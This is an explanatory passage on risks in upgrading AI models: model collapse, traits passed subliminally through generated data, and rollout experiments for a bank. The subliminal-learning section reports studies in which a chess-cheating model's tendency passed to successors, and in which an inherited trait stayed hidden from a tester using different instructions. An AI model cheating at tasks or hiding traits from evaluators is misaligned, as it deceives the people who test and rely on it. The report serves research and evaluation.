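Here α is the share of a new batch that the model generated, *n* is the size of the batch and *N* is the total amount of data including the batch. Each term is the new real data as a share of all the data so far. Any fixed share of real data in each batch, however small, satisfies the condition, but a small share makes learning slow. Halving the mean squared error of the estimated average takes about twice as much data if less than half of each batch is generated, but about 32 times as much if 90% is generated.

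In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), researchers trained ten generations of actual language models on text that was 30% fresh. The losses levelled off when each generation started again from the original model, but continued when each inherited its predecessor's weights. The losses were greater for rare words than for common ones.

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. It also cites critics who consider many collapse scenarios unrealistic. Commercial models have kept improving, so general collapse is avoidable, though average scores could hide losses on rare subjects.

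### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Generated data can also pass on a trait that the data never mention, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained words, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and repeated the process for ten generations.

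The first model mentioned owls every time the researchers asked it to choose an animal. Its immediate successors did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. The original model never did in 300 answers. These rates combine three series of models. The researchers chose two of them because most of their data passed the filter, so the trait might usually fade faster. When the researchers removed the model's standard instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal activity still showed traces of the preference. A tester whose instructions differ from those used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

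Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest that a preference shifts a model's internal activity in a particular direction, and that a copy trained to imitate the model's outputs learns a similar shift. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on.

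More worrying traits can also pass between copies of the same model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on number lists from a model that cheated at chess. The new models tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Skill at counting letters did not pass from one company's model to another's. The researchers did not establish how much such transfer matters in commercial training. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can also pass through the scores that one model gives another during training.

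A bank that upgrades within one developer's model family has more reason to test for inherited faults than a bank that changes supplier.

### Experiments that could separate the versions

In a *staggered rollout*, the bank moves its branches to the new version on different, randomly chosen dates. Comparing branches in the same week removes the effect of interest rates and other conditions that all branches share. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) allows for carry-over by giving the new version a separate effect for each recent week in which a branch used it:

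outcome = branch effect + week effect + τ₁ × (used this week) + τ₂ × (used last week) + … + chance

A branch that switched this week shows only τ₁, while one that switched last week shows τ₁ + τ₂. The method works if carry-over ends after a known number of weeks. The paper mentions that advertising typically affects sales for six to nine months. If the effects of loan advice lasted as long, they would overlap with three or four later versions, each in use for two months.

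A *crossover trial* gives each person both treatments, half of them in each order, so that people serve as their own comparison. Researchers usually leave a *washout*, a break that is long enough for the first treatment's effect to fade. Another of Vicente and Matute's experiments was a crossover without a washout, and its error rates show what can go wrong:

| Order | Errors with AI | Errors without AI | Difference |
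|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 37% | 33% | 4 points |
| AI second | 37% | 7% | 30 points |

Averaging the two orders of the crossover experiment suggests that the AI raised the error rate by 17 percentage points. In the first half, before carry-over could affect anyone, the difference was 30 points (37% against 7%). The average understates the harm by almost half because people who had used the AI kept making its mistakes without it.

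Switching a whole branch back and forth between versions has the same weakness. In a simulation in *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026), a treatment raises the outcome by 3.5 when it is on for two periods in a row, but by only 1 or 0.5 when it is on for just one of them. If researchers switch it on and off at random, the difference between "on" and "off" periods is only about half of the 3.5.

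A washout would help if the habit faded. If the 26 extra percentage points of error after using the AI (33% against 7%) halved every week, fewer than 2 would remain after four weeks. But a customer who took out a five-year loan on the March version's advice will still have the loan when the washout ends.

For effects that last this long, the bank can randomly assign new customers either to one version, which they stay on, or to a holdback group that gets the leaflet. None of them has used an earlier version, so carry-over can't affect the comparison. However, the results would apply only to new customers.

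Experiments on customers can't isolate a fault that a version inherited through its training data, because everyone who uses that version is exposed to the fault. A bank that rents the model would need the developer to train the version twice, with and without its predecessor's outputs, and compare the results.
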